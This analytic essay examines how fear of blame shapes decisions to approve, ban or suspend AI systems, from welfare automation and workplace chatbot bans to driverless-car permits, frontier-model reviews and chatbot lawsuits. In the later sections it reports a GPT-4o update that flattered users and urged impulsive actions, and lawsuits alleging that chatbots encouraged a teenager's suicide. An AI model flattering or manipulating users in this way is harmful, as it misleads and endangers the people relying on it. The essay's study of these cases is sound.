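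In Australia, another automated system was harming people while the royal commission was sitting. A 2022 change to the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a jobseeker's payments, but the employment department's system kept cancelling them without an official making that decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that the department had unlawfully ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The department didn't pause these cancellations until July 2024, about ten months after it learned they might be unlawful.

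There is little direct evidence that officials refused useful automation out of fear. Registers list the systems that agencies use but not those they turned down, and researchers have seldom asked officials about proposals they rejected. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment with Dutch civil servants tested how they used an algorithm but not whether they would approve one.

In the compensation scheme, fear of blame clearly made officials too generous. At least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims, according to seven sources and internal documents cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had treated these parents as victims because the tax office supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter. The tax office's own records showed that many had received letters, but the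 ministers responsible for the scheme blocked officials from using those records. The sources said senior officials and politicians feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

At €30,000 or more each, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million. The ministry replied that it could not know how many payments were mistaken without reassessing every file, and that it had assumed the records were incomplete. If the sources are right, the officials avoided the mistake that had caused the scandal by making more of the opposite mistake, like the tennis umpires who called more balls in once players could challenge them.

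### American agencies and two budget-office memos

The US president's budget office wrote AI rules for all federal agencies before any single scandal forced it to. Its memo M-24-10, of March 2024, covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights. If an agency had not put minimum safeguards in place for a covered system by 1 December 2024, it had to stop using that system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. This reversed the usual burden by requiring someone to act to keep a system in use.

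Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024 and classed 227 as affecting rights or safety. The budget office gave 206 of those, about nine in ten, up to another year to comply. The threat to shut systems down had little immediate effect, though the extensions may have been sensible, since agencies had only eight months to prepare.

President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and in April the Office of Management and Budget replaced its memo M-24-10 with M-25-21. The change followed an election rather than new evidence that federal AI was safer.

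| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, a single category |
| Time to comply | About eight months, with extensions of up to a year | One year |
| Main safeguards | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring, trained human oversight and, where rights are at stake, checks for discrimination and a route of appeal | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring, trained human oversight and a route of appeal |
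| Who can grant a waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing |
| Small pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them |

The test for a waiver stayed much the same. The officer must find that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work, and must report the waiver to the budget office. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to name whoever accepted the remaining risk.

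The larger change was to the officials' role. M-25-21 treats risk aversion and excess procedure as obstacles to using AI, and agencies had to publish strategies for removing them. The White House described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They therefore had more to gain from approvals, while the safeguards left them nearly as exposed to blame as before. The official in the earlier example received 5% of the benefit and half of the blame, and had a threshold of about 0.1%. If adoption now brings that official 20% of the benefit, the threshold rises to about 0.4%, closer to the 1% that suits everyone affected. But an officer who gains from every approval also has a reason to grant waivers freely.

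Agencies have since adopted chatbots quickly. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency negotiated access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 an agency for the first year. The health department offered ChatGPT to all its staff that September, and the Pentagon opened its own platform for commercial models in December. Low prices and better models would have encouraged adoption under either memo, so the speed can't be credited to M-25-21 alone. Most office uses of chatbots also fall outside the high-impact category, where the safeguards and waivers matter.

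### Workplace bans on ChatGPT

Employers faced the same decision earlier, because their staff began using ChatGPT without asking. Samsung's semiconductor division allowed it in March 2023. Within about three weeks, employees had reportedly pasted confidential source code into it twice, and another had entered a meeting recording to get a summary. At the start of May, Samsung banned generative AI on company devices and internal networks and warned staff that they could be fired for breaking the rule.

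JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank also limited it. JPMorgan's restriction was reportedly part of its normal controls on outside software, not a response to a particular incident. But banks had good reason to fear blame, because in September 2022 American regulators had fined large financial firms about $1.8 billion in total after staff discussed business on messaging apps that kept no official record.

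Samsung imposed its ban because of evidence about its own staff, though the company was also embarrassed. The banks reacted to a danger they could foresee and to a penalty they had recently paid for something similar. Both Samsung and the banks chose what risk managers call avoidance. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), a study based on interviews with nine people in British finance, contrasts avoidance with mitigation, which means keeping the activity and controlling its risks.

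They then tried to reduce the risk by giving employees internal tools. Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, in November 2023 and used it to help employees write emails and code. JPMorgan introduced an internal assistant in 2024 and made it available to about 200,000 employees within eight months. Goldman Sachs gave its assistant to the whole firm in 2025. The US House of Representatives similarly banned Microsoft's Copilot from staff computers in March 2024, then began offering it to staff in September 2025.

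These reversals reflected more than a loss of caution. The main danger in 2023 was that confidential text would leave the company and might help train someone else's model. Internal systems and business contracts made this less likely. Refusing AI also became a greater disadvantage as competitors' employees learned to work faster with it. The banks could point to a change in the product that addressed the original objection, whereas Google's leaders loosened their standards in December 2022 before anyone had tested Bard.

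### What executives reported in 2026

Recent surveys suggest that many large employers now respond to AI incidents but refuse few AI systems. In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. These incidents included data exposure, bad decisions by AI and failures of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Only 40% of the affected organisations, or about a third of all those surveyed, changed their AI policy or framework in response.

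When a company wanted to deploy AI before its controls were ready, 56% of surveyed executives said it went ahead within agreed limits, and 33% said it waited. The survey gives no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show whether incidents made companies more willing to wait.

In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, Nordqvist (2026) points out that IBM paid for the survey and sells AI and consulting services. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist adds that a company with an unchanged policy may still have retrained staff or repaired its software. A changed policy is also not necessarily stricter.

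Of the executives, 98% said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed about who would answer for harm by an AI agent. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the head of information or technology. If executives don't know who will be blamed, each may assume it will be someone else.

The consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 202 AI decision-makers on 15 September. It found that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*), although 98% said they had a formal policy. With such a small sample, the 47% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction, even if the respondents were chosen at random.

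*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 36% of its sample of American public companies worth more than $1 billion had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. Among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. This suggests that reviews can produce useful evidence, although EY earns money from assurance work and so benefits from that conclusion.

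Speed seems to be the main reason companies skip AI governance. In a February EY poll of 500 leaders at American technology businesses, 85% put getting to market ahead of AI governance (CIO Dive), and 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous year (EY, 2026). An executive can know about a recent leak and still care more about a launch date, much as FDA reviewers approved drugs sooner when a deadline was near.

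### When refusal moves use out of sight

A refusal removes the risk only if people obey it. Banks had learned this from messaging apps, which staff used on personal phones despite a ban. Employees can also use chatbots without approval, which companies call shadow AI.

Slow approval can lead employees to use unapproved AI even without a formal ban. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In the survey, 33% had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools did not arrive quickly enough, and 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) also reports that 91% of executives said their organisations had such policies.

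These figures are executives' impressions, and 33% is the share of executives who had seen unapproved use, not the share of staff who do it. The information commissioner in Victoria, Australia, had better data. The commissioner's investigation found that nearly 900 employees of the state's families department, about 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help write a court report that played down the danger to a child. In September 2024 the commissioner ordered the department to block such tools for child protection staff.

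Whether banning chatbots makes an organisation safer depends on how many people ignore the ban and how much riskier their secret use is than approved use. Suppose 10,000 employees want a chatbot. Each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a serious leak in a year with an approved version, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with a public version on a personal phone. If the company approves the safer version and everyone uses it, it can expect 0.2 serious leaks a year. If it bans chatbots, it can expect 0.1 if 10% of those employees ignore the ban, but 0.33 if a third do. The expected number of leaks is the same under either policy when one in five ignores the ban.

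Blocking the websites, as Victoria's commissioner required, can keep that share low on work computers but not on personal phones. AI agents are even harder to control this way. According to Neely, 26% of the companies in EY's survey could not detect unauthorised agents running in their own systems.

Managers may prefer a ban even when it makes leaks more likely. A manager who approves a chatbot has to answer for leaks through it, but one who bans it can blame the employee who broke the rule. A ban also gives staff who leak something through the tool a strong reason to keep quiet, so reported leaks can fall while actual leaks rise, and the manager will seem to have been right.

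## Regulators that suspend permission: driverless cars since 2018, frontier models in 2026

A regulator that takes permission away has more to explain than one that refuses it at the start. Passengers lose a service they were using, engineers may lose their jobs, and the company can point to a record of safe operation. Driverless cars have the best safety statistics of any AI system in public use, so comparing the regulator's reaction with the size of the danger is easier than it was for chatbots or fraud detection.

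### The death in Tempe

Arizona set out to attract driverless cars. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company would not apply for a permit, and Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, invited Uber to bring them to his state. On 1 March 2018 he allowed companies to run cars with nobody at the wheel.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away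 from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked up about a second before the impact.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests on 26 March, about 20 months before the Board finished its work. He had seen a police video of the crash, and he called the crash an "unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Other companies could keep testing, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

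Suspending only Uber looks like caution based on evidence, since the crash revealed more about Uber than about its rivals, but it also suited a governor who had reason to fear blame. The Board later listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing causes, and punishing Uber kept attention on the company. The state gave up little by suspending Uber, which had already stopped testing.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Nobody faced charges for removing the second operator or switching off the brakes. The criminal case would have given an executive following it at another company little reason to raise k, the share of the harm an approver expects to bear. The crash hurt Uber more commercially than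 it did under criminal law. The company closed its Arizona operation within months and sold its self-driving unit in December 2020.

### The Cruise crash and what Cruise left out

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to carry paying passengers around San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for the cars themselves, had Cruise halve its fleet.

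On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show all of it but a poor internet connection may have prevented them. Nobody mentioned the dragging to the officials, although more than 100 employees already knew. The firm blamed poor leadership and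 an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than any plan to deceive.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, giving as its grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The official consequences over the following year were:

| Consequence | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends the permits to carry the public and to test without a driver | October 2023 | Unsafe cars and misrepresented information |
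| Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software | November 2023 | What the car did after the collision |
| Public Utilities Commission penalty of $112,500 | June 2024 | Withheld information |
| Federal road-safety regulator's penalty of $1.5 million | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department fine of $500,000 | November 2024 | A false report to federal investigators |

All three financial penalties were for poor disclosure, not the crash. They totaled about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. A year after that, GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing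 competition. A California State Assembly paper still lists Cruise as having lost both permits.

It is hard to tell how much of the suspension was due to the crash and how much to the concealment. After the meeting on 3 October, the DMV let Cruise keep operating. It then learned of the dragging and of Cruise's silence about it, received the full video on 13 October, and suspended the permits 11 days later. The dragging was evidence about the car's safety, because hardly any human driver would knowingly pull over with a person underneath, while Cruise's silence was a reason to doubt its other reports. If a regulator has ten incident reports from a company and comes to suspect that half of them omit the worst part, it should raise its estimate of the danger even though there have been no new incidents.

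Punishing concealment separately also affects what companies do after the next crash. Say that an honest report costs a company C in lost permits and business. Hiding the failure costs nothing unless someone discovers it, which happens with probability q and brings the same cost plus a penalty D. Hiding pays when q(C + D) is less than C, so a regulator that wants honest reports needs

D > C(1 − q)/q.

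If a hidden failure has an even chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for concealment must exceed C, what a company loses by reporting honestly. If only one hidden failure in five is discovered, the extra penalty must be more than four times C. A regulator that reacts more harshly to crashes themselves raises C, and must then also punish concealment more harshly or hear about fewer crashes. The Cruise fines were much too small to deter concealment alone, so most of the deterrent had to come from the lost permits.

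California's regulators remained willing to approve driverless cars after the suspension. The Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo for freeways five months later, in March 2024. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. These decisions make it unlikely that officials had simply become afraid of the next crash.

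### California bars Waymo from freeways

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. It had worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol beforehand, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. In May 2026, its cars began driving into stretches that road crews had closed. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

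Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents around Phoenix and San Francisco, some of which began when cars passed signs closing a ramp (Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). The company changed how its cars handled work zones. On 29 July it began restoring freeway rides, first in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

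On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

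Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, although the DMV has no authority there. The cars in those cities run much the same software, so the evidence alone could justify a wider pause. Waymo also had its reputation to protect, because an injury on a Phoenix freeway that week would have been very hard to defend. The company still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel and provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). As of 18 November, the DMV had set no date.

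The DMV's stated reason for acting was that cars had kept entering work zones "despite" earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), although the timing invites suspicion that an embarrassing video pushed it to act. Repeated entries after a repair are strong evidence that the repair failed. Suppose officials had thought there was an 80% chance that the summer's changes had worked, and that three cars entering one closure had a 5% chance of happening if the changes had worked and a 60% chance if they hadn't. After three cars did enter one closure, officials should put the chance that the changes had worked at only 25%.

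The ban also covered only the roads where the fault had appeared, as one would expect if officials were responding to the fault. The video may have made them act faster. Being able to impose a partial ban probably helped too, since an official who can only revoke a whole permit or do nothing may put off acting. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that broaden the department's enforcement tools and let it restrict or suspend a permit when cars enter an area that emergency officials have closed to them.

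### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo defends its cars by citing their overall record. According to the company's analysis, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. This implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

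Waymo chose its own comparison, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million Waymo miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68% (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Waymo's own percentage measures a different kind of crash, so the gap between the two figures does not show that Waymo exaggerated. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

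The reduction in crashes also varies considerably by city. The Institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the good results. If the record can differ that much between cities, it can differ at least as much between an ordinary street and a freeway with a road crew.

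Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes could hardly have revealed the work-zone fault. The November incidents caused no collision, so a crash count would have left them out. The data also end in June, before freeway rides resumed, so they cover none of the passenger service that ran with the summer's changes. Even if one of the cars had killed a worker, Waymo's total would have gone from about 185 injury crashes to 186, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%.

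Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles from past years may have been driven by a rather different version. Those miles are even less informative about a fault that a recent change introduced. One person's mistake at a closed ramp does not make other drivers more likely to repeat it, but cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way, as three did on one night in Burlingame. A run of harmless entries into work zones does not show that such entries are safe, just as NASA's safe flights before Challenger did not show that flying with damaged seals was safe.

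Waymo still has a reasonable case. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and nobody was hurt. At the rates above, every million miles that passengers travel with human drivers instead of Waymo adds about three injury crashes. Those victims are as hard to identify as the patients who go without an effective drug. Waymo probably prevents fewer crashes per mile on freeways, which have fewer to begin with, and a passenger who takes a slower Waymo through the streets loses only time. But if freeway driving prevented one injury crash per million miles, and the cars entered a closed work zone once every two million miles, each entry would have to cause more than two injury crashes on average for a permanent ban to do more good than harm. People also drive into closed work zones, so a fair test of the fault would compare Waymo's rate with theirs.

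But the DMV imposed a temporary ban, which changes the calculation. If Waymo can repair the fault within months, allowing freeway rides now gains only those months of benefit. In the earlier example, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 99 gave an approval threshold of 1%. If waiting for the repair loses only a tenth of the benefit, the threshold for allowing rides before the repair falls to about 0.1%, even if the regulator doesn't fear blame. Road workers also bear this risk without getting the rides, which an average across everyone on the road doesn't show.

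The regulator was probably right to bar freeway rides until Waymo fixed the fault, even though Waymo was probably also right that its cars were much safer than human drivers overall. They will disagree more sharply if Waymo shows that work-zone incidents have become rare but not that they have stopped. Reimer thinks the cars must be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand further. By that standard, a regulator could refuse a car that would prevent many injuries, and the public would support the refusal.

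### The US government and frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order made the federal government an approver of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, because of a danger with far less of a track record than the danger from driverless cars.

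The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it.

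On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic giving any foreign national access to two models it had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic employees who were not citizens, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone until 1 July.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been about to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Center adds that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. If so, the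 withdrawal of Anthropic's models made OpenAI more cautious, although it gave OpenAI no new information about its own models.

The withdrawal had some evidence behind it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The article objects that the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for judging the warning. It also raises hostility to Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, as a possible motive alongside evidence and fear of blame. Even so, the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

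A jailbreak in Anthropic's models was no direct evidence against OpenAI's, so the limit on GPT-5.6 could suggest a general fear of being blamed for the next large hack. It also makes hostility to Anthropic a less complete explanation. But GPT-5.6 may have had similar hacking abilities, which would be a sound reason for treating both companies alike. Deciding between these explanations would require the test results and the reasons officials gave at the time. The government had not disclosed its order to Anthropic when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it, and Anthropic could report only that the order cited "national security authorities".

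### How secret criteria change the blame

In early August the administration finished its framework for reviewing models and decided not to publish it. People briefed on White House meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. In October Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. He calls the result a de facto licensing system, and so does *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics.

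Published criteria would let officials defend an approval as FDA officials already can, by showing that what they approved had passed the required test. They would also make refusing riskier for officials, because a company that passed and still got no approval could complain with good evidence. Secret criteria remove both effects. They can also let officials deny having approved anything, since the scheme is formally voluntary.

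The table shows how much this could matter, using the official from the earlier examples, who gets 5% of the benefit from an approval. The shares of blame are invented. The table also includes L, what the official personally loses by refusing, which was introduced in the discussion of Google's response to ChatGPT.

| Situation | Share of harm (k) | Cost of refusing (L) | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
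| Secret criteria, and everyone knows who approved | 0.5 | 0 | about 0.1% |
| Published test, and the model passed | 0.25 | 0.05 | about 0.4% |
| Published test, and the model failed | 1 | 0 | about 0.05% |
| Secret criteria, and the official can deny approving | 0.05 | 0 | 1% |

Secrecy can therefore make the same official too strict or fairly relaxed, depending on whether outsiders can trace the approval. The 1% in the last row matches the standard that suits everyone affected only by coincidence, and it would rise if denial were even easier. A published test makes the blame depend on what the official knew about the model, because without one outsiders can judge only the outcome.

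The GPT-5.6 release fits neither secret case neatly. News reports of a "green light" would make it hard for the administration to deny having approved the model, but officials could still point to the word "voluntary" and argue that the decision had always been OpenAI's.

Unlike the power companies in Leaver's model, which expose a commission that treats them too harshly, an AI company may hesitate to expose a wrongful refusal because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI objected only mildly, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" while presenting its cooperation as the best way to a wider release. Pressure against refusal may come instead from people who worry about China. RANE warns that limits on American models could drive customers to Chinese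 rivals, and officials can feel that pressure even when no one knows whether a particular refusal was justified.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download and run. The government was able to get Anthropic's models withdrawn in June because they ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copies, so on safety grounds alone, a check before release would matter more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Officials may have judged open models less capable or more valuable to American industry, but outsiders can't assess that reasoning while the framework is secret.

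Semafor compares the arrangement unfavourably with drug approval and car safety tests, which are not secret, but suggests that the government may not yet have developed a method to hide. There are good reasons to keep some of the tests classified, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for an answer or the identity of the person who decides. When the DMV barred Waymo, it named the fault, gave the dates of the incidents and said what the company would have to demonstrate.

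## Chatbot makers after user deaths and lawsuits, 2024–2026

When the first families sued over chatbots, companies did not need approval from any American regulator to release one, so there was no permit to suspend after a user died. Parents went to court instead, and courts work far more slowly than California's DMV did when it suspended Cruise's permits. But Character.AI and OpenAI both restricted their products before a jury had heard a case against either company.

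### Garcia's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after it refused to release their chatbot LaMDA. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to the company's chatbots.

In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders that August. She alleged that Character.AI had caused her son's death by designing predatory chatbots and marketing them to minors. On the day she sued, the company introduced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Engineers had presumably begun that work earlier, so the suit may have affected the timing of the changes more than their content.

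Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument "at least for now", as The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) put it. She let most of the claims proceed, including the one for wrongful death, but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). Character.AI said that it would keep fighting the case and that it already had features to prevent conversations about self-harm.

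Conway also let Garcia treat the app as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable for injuries the product causes even if the maker was careful, so product liability is closer to outcome accountability. A company that provides a service is usually liable only for negligence, which is closer to process accountability.

No court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases.

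### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

OpenAI changed its release rules before any family had sued it over a death. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then its main model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

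OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence managers had before they launched an update. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said it felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about tone, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release review had no test for it. Managers gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

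People enjoy flattery, so users' approval was poor evidence that the update wasn't flattering them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which probably made the problem worse, and then measured the same kind of approval in the trial. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and users like 80% of updates whether or not they have one. A successful trial then leaves the chance of a problem at 10%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease raises that chance to 25%. Another week of testing would have been a small burden on OpenAI compared with that risk.

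Until then, the tests that could block an OpenAI release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. In its 2 May account, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial had gone well. Under that rule, an objection like the one the Thiokol engineers made before the Challenger launch could be enough to block a model's release.

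The change looks like evidence-driven caution. Users had mocked the update in public, but it had also revealed a specific gap in the review, which the new rule addressed. Counting the launches OpenAI has since delayed because of a model's behaviour would show how much the rule matters in practice.

### The Raine suit and OpenAI's safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August over GPT-4o, which the company had offered since 2024. They alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and encouraged him to end his life. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Watwe (2025), *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

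OpenAI answered in November that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). If the count is right, the safeguards repeatedly detected that he was in danger, yet the conversations continued.

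On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and acknowledged that its existing ones could weaken during long conversations. Changes and outside pressure then followed each other closely:

| Date in 2025 | Legal or political event | Company decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI lists safeguards to improve |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies about chatbots and children | |
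| 16 September | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction |
| 29 September | | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| 13 October | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
| 14 October | | OpenAI's chief executive announces looser rules for adults |
| 28 October | Two senators announce a bill to bar AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
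| 6 November | Families and users bring seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| 25 November | OpenAI answers the Raines' suit | Character.AI's rule takes effect |

The parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, limit some features and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that some of the company's principles were "in conflict". For teenagers, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) ranks safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

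Age prediction, which OpenAI began introducing widely in January 2026, estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. Users whose age is uncertain get the restricted version. If 10 million of 100 million users were under 18, and the software identified 90% of them but misclassified 5% of adults as minors, it would miss 1 million minors and restrict 4.5 million adults. A third of the people with the restricted version would then be adults. Identifying more minors would normally mean restricting more adults.

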